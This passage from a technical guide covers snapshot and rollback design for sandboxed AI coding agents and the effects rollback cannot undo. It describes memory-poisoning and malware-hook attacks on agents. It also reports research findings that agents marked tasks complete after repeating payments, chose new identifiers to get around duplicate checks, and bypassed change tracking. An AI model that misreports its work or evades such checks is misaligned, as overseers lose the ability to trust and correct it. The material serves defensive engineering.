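To save a whole VM, the hypervisor pauses it and records its memory, processor registers and simulated devices. With a copy of the disk from the same moment, this record captures everything inside, including the guest's kernel. Rolling back restores the earlier firewall rules, mounts and processes, even if the agent had gained root and changed them. The host stores the snapshot, so the agent can't delete it from inside the VM.

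Firecracker's snapshot doesn't include the disk, so the operator has to save it separately while the VM is paused. That disk copy doesn't include folders shared from the host, because they aren't stored on the VM's disk. In a product built like Claude Cowork, the user's documents are in such a folder, so restoring the VM would undo the agent's changes to its tools and settings but not to the documents. Undoing those requires a separate snapshot of the shared folder, taken on the host.

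The table compares common methods. The times are typical ranges that Dong and colleagues list, and they depend heavily on the amount of data.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | tracked files | ignored files, files elsewhere, processes | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| Directory copy | every file in the directory | files elsewhere, processes | 100 ms to 10 s | 100 ms to 10 s |
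| `docker commit` and restart | files the container has changed | mounted folders, processes | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | one subvolume or disk volume | nested subvolumes (Btrfs), processes | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | the VM's memory and devices | the disk, shared folders | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms |

(LVM is a Linux system that manages disk volumes beneath the filesystem.)

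### How DeltaBox restores a state in 2 milliseconds

Some agents return to earlier states on purpose. In a tree search, an agent tries several actions, tests the results, and goes back to the most promising state to continue from there. It may roll back after almost every step, so half-second delays add up. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for this kind of work. It runs inside a Firecracker microVM and saves the agent's files and process instead of the whole VM.

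For files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can change its layers without unmounting. At a checkpoint, it makes the writable layer read-only and puts an empty layer on top to hold all later changes. To roll back, it switches to the layers it recorded at the chosen checkpoint and adds another empty layer. The switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds, however old the checkpoint is.

A program may still have a file open from the old layers, so DeltaBox gives each set of layers a generation number and compares it with the file's number at the next access. If they differ, it looks up the file again in the current layers. DeltaBox also stores the layers on XFS, which can share blocks between files, so changing a few bytes of a large file copies only the affected blocks.

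For processes, DeltaBox relies on `fork`, the system call with which Unix programs duplicate themselves. The two processes share their memory through copy-on-write, so the kernel copies only the tables that show where the pages are. DeltaBox uses it in this order:

1. The agent's process finishes an action and calls `fork`. DeltaBox immediately stops the new process and keeps it as a template. The original continues.
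2. To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches the file layers and has the template call `fork`.
3. The process this creates continues from the point where DeltaBox took the checkpoint. The template stays frozen, so DeltaBox can use it again.

`fork` duplicates only the thread that calls it. DeltaBox therefore takes the checkpoint when the agent's process has a single thread, and a separate process handles connections to the model. DeltaBox also saves each template with CRIU in the background. If other threads or child processes are still running, it restores from the CRIU copy instead of the template. If it has removed the template to save memory, it also restores from the CRIU copy, which takes about 9 milliseconds. Without a limit on templates, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

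The developers tested DeltaBox by replaying recorded tree searches on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects such as Django and SymPy. Each search ran for 30 rounds and averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. They also ran the same workload on their own installation of E2B, a sandbox platform that saves whole Firecracker VMs.

| | DeltaBox | Self-hosted E2B |
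|---|---|---|
| Average time per checkpoint | 10.83 ms | 1,072 ms |
| Average time per restore | 1.86 ms | 425 ms |

In a replay of 12 complete searches, saving and restoring took about 42% of the total time with E2B and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. Most of a DeltaBox checkpoint runs while the agent is waiting for its model, so it adds little delay.

However, E2B saves the whole VM from outside, while DeltaBox doesn't save the guest's kernel or any files outside the project it manages. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds also exclude the CRIU copy, and until that copy is complete, the checkpoint exists only in the VM's memory. DeltaBox is the better choice for undoing an agent's ordinary mistakes or letting it try another approach. If an attacker may have gained root in the guest, the operator needs a snapshot that the guest couldn't alter, which justifies a second's delay.

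### How often to take a snapshot

Frequent snapshots slow the agent down, and infrequent ones lose more work when something goes wrong. Young's approximation, which engineers have used since the 1970s for long calculations on unreliable computers, balances the two:

interval = √(2 × snapshot cost × mean time between failures)

The formula comes from adding up the lost time. T is the interval between snapshots, C is the time one snapshot takes, and M is the mean time between failures, all in seconds. Snapshots take up a share C/T of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two snapshots, so it loses T/2 seconds of work. With one failure every M seconds on average, the lost work takes up a share T/(2M) of the time. The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which gives T = √(2CM).

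Suppose an agent makes one mistake an hour that requires a rollback, so M is 3,600 seconds.

| Snapshot cost | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | √(2 × 1 × 3,600), or about 85 seconds | 2.4% |
| 11 milliseconds | √(2 × 0.011 × 3,600), or about 9 seconds | 0.25% |

The faster snapshot saves a little over a minute per hour. That hardly justifies a modified kernel for an ordinary coding session, where a one-second VM snapshot every minute or two is good enough. The saving is much larger for a tree search that rolls back at nearly every step.

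One failure an hour is only an example, since the rate depends on the agent and the task. The best interval grows with the square root of the time between failures, so an error in the estimated failure rate changes the interval by a smaller factor. If failures are four times rarer, the best interval doubles.

The formula assumes that someone notices each failure at once. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, some users noticed the harm late or never. Every snapshot taken between the mistake and its discovery contains the damage. With a snapshot every 9 seconds, a mistake that goes unnoticed for five minutes ends up in about 33 snapshots, so a harness that keeps only the latest 20 has no undamaged one left. It's safer to keep all the recent snapshots, a few older ones at wider intervals, and the one from before the session began.

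The formula also counts only lost work, not harm that a rollback can't repair, such as a leaked key or a payment the agent has sent. More frequent snapshots don't reduce that harm. The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any time, but an agent is more likely to cause damage when it runs a database migration than when it searches for a word. An extra snapshot before a risky command is therefore more useful than a shorter interval throughout.

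Taking snapshots on a strict timer would sometimes interrupt a command halfway through its changes. The harness should instead wait for the next gap between tool calls. It can skip the snapshot if the last command only read files. In one search that Dong and colleagues analysed, 77% of the checkpoints followed such commands.

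## What rollback removes from the machine and what it leaves

A rollback undoes every change within the snapshot's scope, including changes nobody has noticed. This matters most after an attack, because attackers often try to make changes that outlast the session, which is called persistence. Changes outside the snapshot's scope remain after the rollback.

### A compromised session

Suppose an agent is working on a JavaScript project inside a VM, and the host takes a whole-state snapshot at 9:00. At 9:20 the agent runs `npm install`, and npm automatically runs an attacker's installation script from one of the packages. At 11:00 the operator notices a strange connection in the proxy's log and rolls the VM back to 9:00.

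Microsoft (2026) describes a June 2026 attack of this kind, in which attackers put malicious code into 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. The code stole keys, added a rule that let it use `sudo` without a password, and started a program to collect new tokens. The table lists these changes and other common ones.

| What the script or the agent changed | Where the change is | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
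| a line in the shell's start-up file | the VM's disk | gone |
| a scheduled job that copies the project out every hour | the VM's disk | gone |
| the attacker's key in the list of SSH keys allowed to log in | the VM's disk | gone |
| a system package replaced with a modified version | the VM's disk | gone |
| the `sudo` rule | the VM's disk | gone |
| the program that collects tokens | the VM's memory | gone |
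| a hook in the project's `.claude/settings.json` | a folder mounted from the host | still there |
| a malicious package in a shared cache | the host | still there |
| an instruction in the agent's saved memory | the host | still there |
| code that a colleague has merged | GitHub | still there |

Rollback removes the first six changes even if the operator doesn't know about them. This is its main advantage over cleaning the machine by hand, where missing one scheduled job lets the attacker return.

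If a snapshot covers only files, the operator has to stop every process before restoring it. Otherwise the attacker's program, still running, can put its start-up line back a second later.

A rollback also restores the conditions that allowed the attack. At 9:00 the project already depended on the malicious package, so the agent may install it again as soon as it restarts. The operator should first pin the package to a known-good version and turn off installation scripts, as Microsoft recommends. If the attack began with a prompt injection in a GitHub issue, someone has to remove the issue or keep the agent from reading it.

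### Mounted folders, shared caches and merged code

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes malware that persisted in project settings. These settings survive a VM rollback when the project is mounted from the host. Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026, wrote a hook into `.claude/settings.json` and a task into `.vscode/tasks.json`. The hook ran when a Claude Code session started, and the task ran when someone opened the folder in the editor. Both stole credentials again and searched the disk for other repositories to infect.

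The operator can restore the mounted project from a separate snapshot on the host, but that may not be enough. According to OpenSourceMalware, the worm also wrote its editor task into up to fifty branches of every repository that the victim's GitHub account could access. A developer who restores the project and then switches to an infected branch brings the task back, so someone has to check every branch on GitHub.

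Shared caches cause a similar problem. Teams often let several sandboxes use one package cache to avoid repeated downloads. If the agent can write to the cache, it can leave a modified package there, and the restored machine may install that package again. Other sandboxes may install it too. The operator should empty the cache after a compromise, or mount it read-only from the start and let a separate program fill it.

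Once someone merges the agent's code, it exists on GitHub and on the computer of every colleague who has downloaded it. The team has to add a commit that reverses the change, then restart or rebuild anything that ran the code.

### Saved agent memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, in project files such as `CLAUDE.md` or in a store that the harness manages. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) describes how an attack can use this memory. The attacker's text enters during normal use, stays in saved state, and returns to the model's context in a later session, where it changes what the agent does. *MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an agent can save an outside instruction as a rule and still apply it after the original web page or document is gone.

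Malware can also edit the memory file directly. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests in which an add-on appends a section called "Operational Preferences" to the file. The agent loads this section at its next start as if the agent had written it. A typical entry tells the agent never to hide passwords when it displays a configuration file. Li et al. note that such changes usually remain after the user removes the add-on.

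In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models in the files of a fictional software engineer. One planted rule told the agent to make every new Python file print the engineer's private SSH key, supposedly for a license audit. They then gave the agent ordinary tasks over one or more sessions. Untrusted content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files, but instructions already in those files could affect both the current session and later ones. How often this happened varied considerably with the model and the attacker's goal.

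This suggests that operators should pay particular attention to the other ways text gets into memory files. Users copy `CLAUDE.md` files from public repositories, and installation scripts can modify these files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's global memory files and added a hook. The changes affected every project and survived a reboot. Anthropic has since closed that route. Because the files were in the user's home directory, restoring only the project would not have removed the changes.

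Operators can't assume that a memory product has a working undo function. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. The survey also warns that summaries and search indexes may keep a deleted entry's content. The safest approach is to store memory in plain files, snapshot them on the same schedule as the machine, and restore both to the same date. For a task that involves untrusted material, the operator can mount the memory read-only.

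### Choosing a clean snapshot

The snapshot has to be older than the compromise, which may be much older than the first symptom. Suppose an operator takes a snapshot every night and keeps the latest seven:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | The operator's system takes the last clean snapshot. |
| 0 | An attacker compromises the machine. |
| 6 | The system deletes the snapshot from day −1 to make room for a new one. |
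| 10 | The operator discovers the compromise. The remaining snapshots are from days 3 to 9. |

The last clean snapshot disappeared four days before anyone looked for it, and all seven remaining snapshots contain the attacker's changes. Restoring the oldest would lose a week of work and leave the attacker with access.

To be sure of having a clean snapshot, the operator needs to keep snapshots for at least this long:

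retention = time until discovery + interval between snapshots

The last clean snapshot may be almost one full snapshot interval older than the compromise. An operator who takes nightly snapshots and discovers the compromise after ten days therefore needs eleven days of retention. Keeping four weekly snapshots alongside the seven nightly ones would also have worked, but the best clean snapshot would then be between 10 and 17 days old, so the operator might lose an extra week of changes.

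Even four weeks may be too short. CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* reports that a stolen Red Hat login cookie was available on criminal sites for nearly seven weeks before the June attack. This is one case, and CybelAngel sells the monitoring it recommends, so it's weak evidence about how long compromises usually stay hidden. But it shows why an operator should keep the machine's original image indefinitely.

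To find out when a machine was compromised, the operator can look up when it installed a known malicious package, or find the first unexpected connection in a log that the agent couldn't edit. The operator can also compare successive snapshots, since the compromise happened no later than the first one with an altered start-up file. If the evidence conflicts, it's safer to go by the earliest suspicious event.

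An old snapshot also lacks recent security updates, so the operator should install these before giving the machine its normal network access. If no clean snapshot exists, the operator has to rebuild the machine from the original image, a reviewed commit and known-good package versions. The operator can copy data files from a compromised snapshot, but should not copy programs, hooks or settings from it.

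### Protecting snapshots from the agent

If the agent might escape from the VM to the host, the operator needs a copy of the snapshots on another machine. That machine should log in to the host and fetch the snapshots, so that the host holds no password an attacker could use to delete the copies.

An agent may also be able to get old snapshots removed without permission to delete them. If the harness takes a snapshot after every command and keeps the latest 20, an agent can replace them all by running 20 trivial commands. A retention rule based on age prevents this. If the system deletes old snapshots when the disk is full, the operator also needs to limit the agent's disk use.

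### Keeping the compromised state as evidence

Restoring the machine immediately can destroy the information needed to choose a clean snapshot. The compromised state may also show which keys the attacker could read, which repositories received malicious code and whether other machines need attention. A safer order is:

1. Pause the VM.
2. Save its disk and memory, along with any mounted folders.
3. Revoke the keys that the session could reach.
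4. Examine a copy on an isolated machine to find out when the compromise began.
5. Restore an earlier snapshot, remove the cause and supply new keys.

Pausing comes before revoking because Microsoft found that the June malware planted a decoy token and could delete the user's home directory if someone revoked that token. A paused program can't delete anything, and pausing takes only seconds, so it barely delays revoking the stolen keys.

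Snapshots kept as evidence can contain secrets. The June malware searched the memory of the program that runs GitHub's automated builds and found readable passwords there. A whole-state snapshot copies the same kind of memory to disk. If a developer deletes `.env` today, last week's snapshot still contains it. Snapshots therefore need encryption, a short list of people who may read them and a deletion date. Keeping them longer makes it more likely that there is a clean one to restore, but it also keeps old secrets for longer. This tradeoff matters less if the real keys never enter the VM.

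Investigators also have to keep the evidence away from other agents. After the February 2026 exercise in which an employee ran a malicious prompt, Anthropic staff shared the prompt on internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Discarding the machine after each task

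An operator can create a new machine for each task and delete it afterwards instead of repairing a long-lived one. Anthropic does this when Claude runs code in claude.ai, where each session has a temporary filesystem. For a coding task, the operator starts a VM from a fixed image, copies in the project, lets the agent work and exports only the changes to the code.

| | Rolling back | Discarding after each task |
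|---|---|---|
| When the attacker's changes disappear | after someone notices the compromise | at the end of the task |
| What the operator has to find out | when the compromise began | nothing, if the image is clean |
| What is lost | everything since the snapshot | everything the operator didn't export |
| Main cost | storing and protecting snapshots | preparing a machine for every task |

Discarding the machine is safer for untrusted work because it also removes undetected compromises. It suits tasks with a small, definite result, such as fixing a bug. It's less convenient when an agent needs a large database, a slow build or several days of work in the same environment. Snapshots are still useful during a task because they let the agent undo a mistake without starting over.

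A disposable machine limits how long an attacker can stay, but a script can steal a key within seconds. If the operator builds the image with a malicious package, every new machine starts compromised.

### Reviewing the exported changes

Once the VM is gone, the exported changes are the main way it can still cause harm, provided that the network rules held and the real keys stayed outside the VM. These changes are also valuable to an attacker because a developer may run the code on a laptop or install it on a production server, where it has far more access than it had in the VM.

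The export should be a patch, which is a text file listing the changed lines, and not a copy of the whole project folder. This leaves behind `.git`, with its hooks and settings. On the host, the developer can list the changes without applying them:

`git apply --stat --summary task.patch`

This command shows which files the patch changes and whether it creates, deletes or renames any. It doesn't matter if an attacker controlled the VM that produced the patch, as long as the reviewer reads exactly the file that Git will apply.

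An automatic check can reject symbolic links, unexpected binary files and changes outside the task's directories. It can also flag new dependencies, installation scripts, editor settings, agent instructions and files in `.github/workflows`, which GitHub uses for automated builds. A person should read the flagged changes first, because they can cause code to run without anyone choosing to run it.

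The reviewer should read the patch as text before opening the changed project in an editor or agent, since either may run commands from the project's settings. Any tests should run in another disposable machine.

Author names and commit messages are poor evidence that a change is safe. The June malware added its own code to victims' repositories under the name of GitHub's automation account, with a message about updating dependencies. It skipped protected branches, which usually have extra rules for changes, such as a required review. Protecting every branch the team builds or releases software from would therefore have blocked this route.

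A reviewer can still miss a subtle flaw, especially in a long patch. Smaller tasks help because they produce shorter patches. If the agent's memory carries over to the next machine, it is a second export and needs its own review.

### Deciding when to roll back

After a suspected compromise, the operator should restore the whole machine, since nobody can list every change the attacker made. After an ordinary mistake, restoring only the affected files is often enough and keeps the rest of the session's work, but a person or program has to notice the mistake first.

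Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, bases the decision on the command's exit code, the number that a program returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success. The December 2025 design treats each command as a transaction, which either takes full effect or leaves no trace:

1. A set of rules classifies the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain.
2. The sandbox runs safe commands, such as `git status`, without a snapshot. It refuses unsafe ones, such as `rm -rf /`.
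3. Before an uncertain command, such as `pip install`, it copies the workspace.
4. It runs the command and checks the exit code.
5. If the code isn't zero, it restores the copy. If the code is zero, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

Yan tested the design on a 250-megabyte Python project, using a very small model with about 26 million parameters. In 20 attempts at each of four categories, the sandbox ran every read-only command, blocked every forbidden one, reversed every failed change and kept every valid one. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds, compared with 4.69 seconds without the sandbox. The paper gives this overhead as 14.5%, but the two times imply about 39%.

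These perfect scores don't cover the most important case, where a program exits successfully but the result isn't what the user wanted. The exit code only shows whether the program completed its own instructions.

| Command | Exit code | What the sandbox does |
|---|---|---|
| an installation that fails halfway | not zero | restores the workspace, as intended |
| a test run that finds a bug and saves a report | not zero | restores the workspace and deletes the report |
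| a clean-up script that also deletes the source code | zero | keeps the damage and deletes the only good copy |

In the last row, the script runs as written, so it reports success. The sandbox then commits the deletion and discards the snapshot the user needs. The rules in the first step help only if they classify the script as harmful by its name. The sandbox should therefore keep the snapshot until someone has checked the file changes.

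YoloFS, from Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent a list of each command's changes and lets the agent undo them, but only the user can make them permanent.

The researchers tested this on the eleven projects with hidden damage described earlier, without telling the agent to look for it. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of the eleven tasks. In one, a formatting command rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw the list, returned to the earlier snapshot, and read the script to find out why.

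In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage:

| Task | What the command did | How the agent explained it |
|---|---|---|
| deploy the project | copied the source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original | normal for a deployment |
| install dependencies | replaced the settings and `.env` with production defaults | safe and expected during installation |
| correct the configuration | reset two configuration files | expected corrections |

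YoloFS still held these changes for review, so the user could reject them and recover the original files. The deployment command was a short script that the agent could have read. The agent didn't have the source code for the three precompiled programs, but it undid the damage from two of them. Whether the damage looked like a normal part of the task seems to have mattered more than whether the agent could read the code.

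The result may not carry over to ordinary projects. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so one deleted file stood out. A real build can change thousands of files, and a harmful change would be much easier to miss in the list. The researchers also tested self-correction with YoloFS on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every task involved a faulty command, not an attack on the agent. An agent following an attacker's instructions may keep the attacker's changes, so the operator shouldn't rely on the agent's judgment when deciding whether to roll back.

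## Effects outside the machine that rollback cannot undo

If an agent sends an email and the operator then restores an earlier snapshot, the agent has no record of the email, but the recipient still has it. Distributed systems researchers call this the output commit problem, which arises when a computer is restored to a state from before it sent a message to another computer. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the problem from as early as 1985 and applies it to AI agents.

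The traditional solution is to hold each message until the sender has saved a state that it will never have to roll back past. That works for crashes, because the system restores the latest saved state. It doesn't help an operator who restores a snapshot from before an agent's mistake, because the operator is deliberately going back past what the agent did.

| What the agent did | What remains after a rollback | What the operator can still do |
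|---|---|---|
| paid an invoice | the payee has the money | ask for a refund |
| sent an email | the recipients have the message | send a correction |
| changed a remote database | the new values, and whatever other programs did with them | write back the old values, if a copy exists |
| published a package | the registry's copy and every download | withdraw the version and warn users |
| created a key for a cloud service | the key still works | revoke it, if anyone knows it exists |

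The repairs in the last column are new actions that don't erase the original ones. A customer refunded for a double charge may still have gone overdrawn in the meantime.

The effect in the last row is easy to overlook. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to replace a cloud key. The agent creates the new key but fails before recording its name. After a restore, it creates another key and manages that one. The first new key still works, but nobody is tracking it. After a rollback, an operator should therefore check the service's own list of keys and servers for any that the agent has no record of.

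### Why a restored agent pays twice

Conventional programs can also repeat an action after a restore, and many payment services can prevent this. The program attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result without making another payment.

This only works if the program sends the same identifier both times. After a restore, a language model writes the request again and may make up a new identifier. Small rounding differences in the graphics processor can change the text even when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero.

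Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send Bob $500:

1. The agent framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up an identifier and sends the request. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint, so the agent has no record of the transfer.
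5. The agent requests the transfer again with a new identifier. The bank finds no match and pays another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, and the bank has recorded two valid transfers. In this example Bob controls the confirmation service, so he could cause the crash on purpose, but an accidental crash would have the same result.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in a simulated bank, using Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The difference is convincing, but the researchers used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the transfer. The trials therefore show that the failure is easy to produce, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues also found public reports of repeated actions or related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails and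 charges, though many of these followed a retry or an approval rather than a restore.

Agents seem to handle identifiers better when they can still see their first attempt. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models with simulated services that sometimes timed out. When every service accepted identifiers, the agents used them in 98% of sessions, and the share of sessions with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. These agents could copy the identifier from the earlier request because it was still in their conversation. A restored agent may have lost that part of the conversation.

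Some models don't reuse identifiers even when the conversation is intact. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code had failed after completing some of its changes. In a small pilot with 17 sessions and one model, requiring identifiers didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new ones. When the system reported a conflict with completed work, the model chose another identifier to get around it.

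Operators can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, either. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the sessions where they had repeated an action.

### How common faults after a restore are

For *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a random checkpoint in every session and looked for five kinds of fault. A session could have more than one.

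| Fault after the restore | Share of 1,735 sessions |
|---|---|
| the checkpoint left out something the agent needed | 67% |
| restored parts, such as files and conversation, came from different points in the session | 28% |
| something outside the checkpoint had changed since | 11% |
| the agent repeated a step and got a different result | 68% |
| an outside action remained, but the agent's record of it was gone | 2.3% |

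The last figure is low because most of the tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that pays invoices would have many more chances to repeat an action outside the machine. The highest figures may overstate the damage, because the researchers counted any difference that could change a task's outcome, whether or not it caused harm.

E2B, one of the five systems, takes snapshots of the whole VM. It had neither of the first two faults but still had the other three. A more complete snapshot makes the restored machine internally consistent, but doesn't make it match the outside world.

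### Identifiers that the model doesn't choose

The harness, rather than the model, can assign the identifier. If the task is to pay invoice 1042, for example, the harness stores the identifier `pay-invoice-1042` outside the snapshot and attaches it to the payment request. After a restore, the harness attaches the same identifier, and the bank returns the first receipt.

This is harder when the harness doesn't know in advance what the agent will do. It can calculate an identifier from the request's contents, but it has to choose which fields to include. If it uses only the payee and amount, two separate $500 invoices from Bob get the same identifier, and the bank pays only one. If it uses the whole text of an email and the restored agent changes one word, the email gets a new identifier and is sent again.

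Trofimov and Novikov estimated how well such identifiers would have worked in sessions their agents had completed. In 30 sessions, the agent's recovery from an error had left lasting harm. Identifiers based on the request's contents would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of them, depending on the fields used. But in 30 sessions, most of which had no lasting harm, the identifiers would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, an agent might empty a shopping cart after the shop rejected its order, then have to add the same product again.

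In a third of the harmful recoveries, the harm came from a new action, either deleting something or ordering the wrong product, so a check for repeated actions would have missed it.

Identifiers also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that calculate identifiers from chosen fields and, by default, detect repeats for 24 hours. If an operator restores a snapshot from two days earlier, the agent could repeat a payment whose identifier has expired. Many services don't accept identifiers at all.

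Without an identifier, the agent can check whether the action has already happened before trying again. This works well if the first request has finished. In Li's tests, leading models told to act exactly once repeated an action in 0.5% of sessions where the reply had been lost but a check could reveal the result. They repeated it in 56% of sessions where the first request was still on its way.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose the agent sends a payment request and gets no reply. If the request never reached the bank, the agent has to send it again to complete the task. If the request is only delayed, every check also shows no payment, so the agent sends it again and the bank later processes both. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Pausing the VM doesn't stop a request that has already left, so an operator who checks a bank account immediately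 after a rollback may see no payment even though one will still go through.

### A log outside the snapshot

The harness can keep a log of the agent's outside actions in a place that a rollback doesn't affect. Before the restored agent takes an outside action, the harness checks the log to see whether the agent already took it.

If the harness makes a payment and crashes before logging it, the restored agent pays again. If it instead logs the payment as complete and crashes before paying, the restored agent skips the payment. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a crash between the two steps. Logging after the action led to a repeated or missing action in 90 cases, and logging before it did so in 93.

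The harness can avoid guessing by making one entry before the action and another after it. If a crash leaves only the first entry, the outcome is uncertain. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that works this way and never automatically resends an action with an unknown outcome. If the service can supply a receipt, the runtime may use it to determine what happened. Otherwise the task waits for someone to check, which is slow but much safer than paying twice.

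Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a proxy that logs irreversible actions and has a second model compare each new request with the log after a restore. The second model ignores details that normally change, such as identifiers and times, and compares those that show what the agent wants, such as the recipient and amount. In the $500 example:

- If the restored agent again asks to send Bob $500, ACRFence returns the first receipt without contacting the bank.
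- If the agent asks to send Carol $500 instead, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the agent the earlier transfer. The agent has to declare that it is starting a different course of action before it can continue.
- If the agent tries to reuse a credential that works only once, ACRFence warns it before sending the request.

This would catch a reworded email that a calculated identifier would miss. But the second model can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it. Zheng and colleagues had not implemented ACRFence when they wrote the paper, so there are no figures for how often it would block a legitimate action or allow a duplicate.

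A log also has to cover every route the agent can use. In Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, the model bypassed the program meant to track changes in 503 of 823 change requests, though most of those 503 failed. When the researchers blocked direct requests, the model used the program every time. For an agent with a shell, the log should therefore be part of the network proxy on the host, and the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to tell one action from another.

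The harness can also keep the agent's conversation when it restores the files, so the agent remembers what it has sent. Planarian, the system from Guo and colleagues that pairs CRIU with ZFS, does this and adds a note describing the restored state. Without the note, the conversation could mislead the agent, for example by showing that the tests passed when the restored files predate the bug fix.

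### Used tokens and revoked permissions

A rollback can also restore a permission the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a token meant to work once. The agent uses it, and then someone restores a checkpoint from just before the deletion. The token is back in the agent's memory, with no record of its use. The agent may now use it to delete a different customer's data.

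Whether this works depends on the service. Some services check only the token's digital signature, which is still valid. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a simulated approval service of this kind accepted the reused token in both trials. When the service kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the design, since a service without a record has no way to distinguish the first use from the second.

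The record of used tokens also has to survive a restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's own database from a snapshot. The operator of the approval service should keep this record out of the agent's rollback and take great care if restoring it separately. It also helps if each token specifies the exact action, so that approval to delete one customer's data can't authorize the deletion of another's.

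Permissions that last longer can return in a similar way. An operator might take away an agent's right to push code on Tuesday, then restore a checkpoint from Monday in which the agent still has that right. When Agent libOS starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones:

| Permission | In Monday's checkpoint | On Tuesday | After the restore |
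|---|---|---|---|
| read the repository | yes | yes | yes |
| push code | yes | revoked | no |
| send one email | yes | already used | no |

The new copy gets only permissions that appear in both, and Zhang's design also removes any that have expired or that have a limited number of uses. The copy may need to ask for some of these again, but it can't regain a permission that someone has revoked.

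This check doesn't prevent duplicates, since an agent that is still allowed to make payments can repeat one. It also covers only permissions that the runtime manages, so a restored copy of an ordinary API key works until the service revokes it. Narrowly scoped tokens that expire quickly limit the damage in that case.

Facts, like permissions, can go out of date. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that saves a list of current employees before sending them confidential documents. If someone leaves the company and the operator then restores the old list, the agent may send that person the documents. The harness should make the agent look up such facts again after a restore. Saved notes should also contain dates and version numbers, because words like "now" and "current" mean something different after a restore.

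### Reversing changes to a remote database

Some outside changes have an exact opposite. Planarian takes advantage of this by sending the agent's requests through a proxy that prepares a way to reverse each one. The prototype supports SQL, the standard language for database commands. Suppose an agent cancels all of customer 42's orders:

1. The proxy saves the rows that the command will change, including their old status.
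2. It runs the agent's command.
3. It records which rows the command affected.
4. On a rollback, it writes back the old values. If the agent has made several changes, the proxy reverses the latest one first.

The database treats the first three steps as a single transaction, so it can't make the change without also saving the information needed to reverse it. The proxy rejects any request it can't reverse. In a test with 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time, including the time for snapshots after every request and a rollback at the end.

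The method assumes that nobody else changes the data in the meantime. If a colleague has edited one of the orders since the agent cancelled it, writing back the old values could erase that edit. If the cancellation led the warehouse to unpack a parcel, the database will show an active order for goods that are no longer on their way.

Planarian also lets an agent try several approaches in parallel from one snapshot. The copies can't share a remote database, because their changes would interfere with each other. Unless the database can create separate branches, Planarian blocks the new copies from using the proxy. This makes parallel work less useful, but it prevents a copy from undoing changes that another copy still needs.

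### Holding actions until someone has reviewed them

If an action can't be reliably undone, the harness can hold it until a person approves it. The agent might save an email as a draft or prepare a payment for someone else to release. If the operator rolls back before approval, the harness discards the draft or pending payment along with the other changes. This is the traditional solution to the output commit problem, with a person deciding when it is safe to send the message.

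Holding actions for review also covers first-time mistakes, such as an order for the wrong product. But the agent can't take any step that depends on the reply until the action is approved. For example, it may need a booking number to arrange the rest of a trip. Review also brings back the approval fatigue described at the start, so the operator should reserve it for actions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse. Agent libOS, for example, requires a person's approval for destructive Git operations, and each approval works only once, for the exact operation the person saw.

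Holding an action no longer helps once the harness has released it. The harness should record approvals outside the snapshot, because restoring the snapshot may otherwise give the agent back an approval for a payment that has already gone out.

### Starting one snapshot twice

E2B lets a developer start several sandboxes from one snapshot that includes memory. This saves start-up time, but each copy begins with the same secrets and identity.

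| What the copies share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
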